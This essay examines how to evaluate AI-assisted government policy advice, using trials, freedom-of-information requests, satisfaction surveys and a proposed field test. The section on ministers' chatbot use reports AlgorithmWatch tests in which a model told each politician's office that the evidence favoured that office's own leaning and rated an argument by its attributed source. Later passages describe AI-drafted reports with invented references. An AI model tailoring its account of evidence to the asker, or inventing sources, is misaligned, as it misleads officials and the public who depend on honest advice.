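So some readers do use a warning about an adviser as a whole. A policy memo needs a more specific warning, such as "nobody knows how much children transmit the virus", and none of these experiments tested whether officials act on one. A researcher could give two groups of officials the same memo but include that warning for only one group. If the warning works, the officials who read it should more often ask for the household tracing results or choose a closure that is easy to reverse.

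### A randomized trial at a central bank

For *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) recruited 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7 percent of its workforce, for a trial. Each participant chose to work on either documents or data and took a first test without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for the main task.

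In the documents task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's published financial report. Two graders scored each answer without knowing who had used AI. The AI users averaged 2.21 and the others 1.89, a difference of 17 percent, or about 12 percent after adjusting for people's backgrounds and first-test scores. The AI users said they finished in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for the others. In the data task, however, the AI users scored 32.3 out of 40 and the others 36.5.

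The AI users did well when one section of the document contained the answer, and less well when they had to gather information from throughout it. Advice on school closures has to combine evidence about infection, learning and family life, so the average gain may not apply to it.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that the weaker half of the staff benefited most in the documents task, with average scores rising from 1.38 on the first test to 2.12 with AI. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next.

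This is good evidence that AI can help officials with some tasks and hurt them on others, but not evidence about judgment, because the questions could be answered from the material. Other research with policymakers is even further from measuring the quality of decisions. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economists' experiments, lists a trial of AI tools in policymaking with a start date of 21 August 2026. The trial will measure people's attitudes, their use of the platform and, through a single survey question, how they say they use evidence.

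### What ministers ask chatbots

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, reports that officials increasingly use language models to summarize evidence and suggest policies. Outsiders rarely see these exchanges. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, describes asking for the prompts that Germany's chancellor, digital minister and research minister had written in their official roles.

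The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots as minister. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent one or two hours a day with them, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. Both statements can be true only if structuring his thoughts this way does not count as official work. The research ministry gave a similar reply about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellor's office had not answered when AlgorithmWatch published its findings.

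In a more successful British request, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". A reader can learn about a minister's interests and assumptions from prompts like these, but also needs to know how the chatbot replied and what the minister did next to judge whether it changed anything.

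Without such records, people have to guess. After the American government announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the figures, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula for fixing trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that this doesn't prove officials got it from a chatbot. The formula is simple enough that a person could have thought of it.

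AlgorithmWatch also tested how models respond to the kind of context officials might add to a prompt. In one test, a model had to answer emails about regulating AI from the offices of two German politicians. It told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that the evidence favoured caution, both with "medium confidence". Each email also explained its sender's worries, so the model may have been responding to those rather than to the party. Either way, an official could have passed on an assessment of the evidence that depended on who was asking.

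Another test changed only the source of an argument. A model rated a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to a group known for opposing nuclear power. AlgorithmWatch points out that many people would find the argument more convincing from a former opponent. The model doubted that the group had written it, which is sensible but does not affect whether the argument is sound. AlgorithmWatch presents these as examples from a small set of tests, and the effect did not appear every time.

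### What satisfied users can show

Governments have mostly evaluated AI tools by asking the people who use them. More than 20,000 British civil servants tried tools such as Microsoft Copilot for three months. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* reports savings of almost two working weeks per person per year, and Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* gives an average satisfaction score of 7.7 out of 10. In the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury*, almost two thirds of users found Copilot helpful for basic administration, but its value for complex work was limited.

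Surveys like these are a good way to learn whether a tool is convenient, which tasks people use it for, and what annoys them, but a poor way to learn whether its advice is sound. An official who doesn't notice that a memo leaves out the best option has no reason to be dissatisfied with it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

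Interviews with officials can show more about an AI tool than a score does. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has built an AI tool called Policy Atlas that finds and summarizes research on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which 50 people tried it on real policy questions, 40 in the health department and the rest in the Cabinet Office. One research officer said it had saved a great deal of time in finding out what other countries do, but understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

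Policy Atlas and Kanders conclude that the tool speeds up the search for evidence, not the judgment that follows, but officials may have to judge more material in the same time. If an official has four hours to weigh options and the tool supplies nine instead of three, the time for each falls from 80 minutes to less than 27. The pilots had no comparison group and were run by the tool's makers, so the results can't show whether the resulting advice was better.

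The interviews also suggest that caveats could get lost as advice is shortened for a briefing. Former advisers to the prime minister wanted a quick overall view of the evidence that they could put straight into a briefing. An AI summary's finding that a policy worked in two countries with unusually well-staffed schools might become "worked in two countries" in an official's memo and "proven abroad" in the briefing. If each of three people in a chain keeps a caveat 70 percent of the time, the caveat reaches the minister about 34 percent of the time.

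### Four ways of reading 63 documents

An official's choice of method can also shape the evidence before anyone writes a memo. The economist Diane Coyle and Aleksei Turobov, who had tested Claude on the contaminated blood scheme, compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) summarizes the results.

| Method | What it produced | Main weakness |
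|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading closely | The deepest analysis, including unstated assumptions | Slow |
| A statistical program that groups words | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |
| GPT-4 in a chat window, with a written protocol | 713 labels with quotations, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes | Sometimes ignored instructions or produced spurious results |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to 9 | Treated each document separately |

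All four found the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security. But the automatic script relied on rules that the researchers wrote to merge the original 57 themes into nine. Different rules could have merged a concern about workers' rights into "economic development", and a minister reading the summary would not have known that the concern had been raised.

Turobov and Coyle found no technical test for choosing the best method, because the choice depends on how an institution values speed, cost, depth and control. They also used the experts as the standard for depth, so the comparison could not show whether the experts had missed anything. They recommend that a named official approve the method and that every analysis have a written protocol, which would let a reviewer find the merging rules and try others.

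### Reports with invented sources

The best-known failures of AI in government advice involve references that don't exist. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on a computer system that penalizes jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report without changing its recommendations, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000.

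In a British case that came to light in January 2026, West Midlands Police had advised that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham. Among its evidence, the force cited an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable told MPs that the error came from Microsoft Copilot. An official inspection also criticized the force for confirmation bias, because it had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured.

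Anyone with a list of fixtures could find the invented match in minutes, but it took an inspection to find the one-sided search, which would have distorted the advice even if every match had been real. Similarly, Rudge could show that a reference in the Australian report was false by looking for it, but to show that a recommendation was unwise, someone would have to know what else the department could have done and what each choice would have led to.

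Public scandals are therefore a misleading sample of what goes wrong. Suppose that, of 100 AI-assisted reports, 10 contain an invented source and 30 overlook a decisive fact. If outsiders discover half of the invented sources but only 2 percent of the overlooked facts, newspapers will report about five cases of invented sources and perhaps one of poor judgment. A government that responds by automating reference checks will prevent the invented sources but not the more common errors of judgment.

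Poor judgment can stay hidden for years even when AI is not involved. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a 2014 British reform that gave private companies much of the work of supervising offenders and paid them partly by how many reoffended. The reoffending figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could tell which company had caused a change. The number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

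A parliamentary committee warned in writing in 2016 that the payment scheme could not work. A reviewer can read its reasons today and judge them by what the committee knew then. That makes the warning stronger evidence than Gilbert's argument that anyone working in the field could have explained the problem in advance, which is easy to say afterwards.

### What a field test of judgment would need

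To test AI advice on real decisions, a government would have to create records like that routinely. It could store a sealed file for each decision in the test.

| What to store | Why a reviewer needs it | In the school-closure case |
|---|---|---|
| The official's view before seeing AI advice | To tell influence from agreement | "Probably close, 60 percent sure" |
| Prompts, full replies, and the model's name and version | To see what the AI system contributed | The reply that mentioned household tracing |
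| The information available that day | To avoid blaming anyone for later discoveries | Case numbers, but no tracing results |
| Each draft, up to the minister's briefing | To see where a caveat disappeared | "Transmission unknown" cut from the second draft |
| The decision and the minister's reasons | To check whether the advice had any effect | A two-week closure with a review |

The information has to be saved on the day, because web pages change and search results vary. If a survey published two weeks later shows that children rarely infect anyone, a reviewer who sees it will find the earlier uncertainty hard to imagine. To guard against outcome bias, reviewers also should not know how the decision turned out, but they could not avoid knowing this for a national school closure. The panel could grade files on such well-known decisions within days of the decision, or the test could use less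 famous ones, such as whether a town should close a library.

Reviewers would also need something to compare the decisions with. The test could randomly assign officials to work with or without AI, with any sign of AI use removed before grading. It should also include the AI system's unedited recommendation, in case officials' changes make the advice worse. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several other designs. In a crossover trial, each official works both with and without AI, but someone who has learned from AI to list assumptions may go on doing so without it. In a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually gets the tool, in random order. This design avoids the crossover trial's problem and may be easier for a department to accept.

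How often officials see AI advice could also affect how much they rely on it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more likely to follow an algorithm as they receive its recommendations in a larger share of their cases. If officials behave like this, a pilot that offers AI advice on one decision in ten will underestimate how much they will rely on it when they receive it on every decision.

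The test could use slightly fewer people than the trial at the Central Bank of Ireland. Suppose reviewers score each decision from 1 to 5, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and AI advice raises the average by 0.3. A trial would then need about 175 decisions with AI advice and 175 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each official makes five decisions, and lasting differences between officials account for a fifth of the variation in scores, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. Each group would then need about 315 decisions from 63 officials, for a total of 126 officials.

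Scores for a minister's decision don't measure whether the minister understood it. A few days later, an interviewer could ask the minister to say, without looking at the memo, which missing fact mattered most, who would lose from the decision, and what finding would reverse it. A minister who had read a good memo on closing schools should be able to mention transmission by children and the pupils' lost lessons. If ministers who use AI decide faster but can't answer these questions, the advice has saved them time but weakened their judgment.

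Keeping records may change how people behave. A minister who expects their prompts to appear in a newspaper may ask only safe questions, or ask the riskier ones on a private phone. A government could reduce this risk by letting independent reviewers see the files immediately and publishing them only after some years. It would also have to count private use for official work as official use, or the archive would leave out conversations like those Wildberger described to *Die Zeit*.
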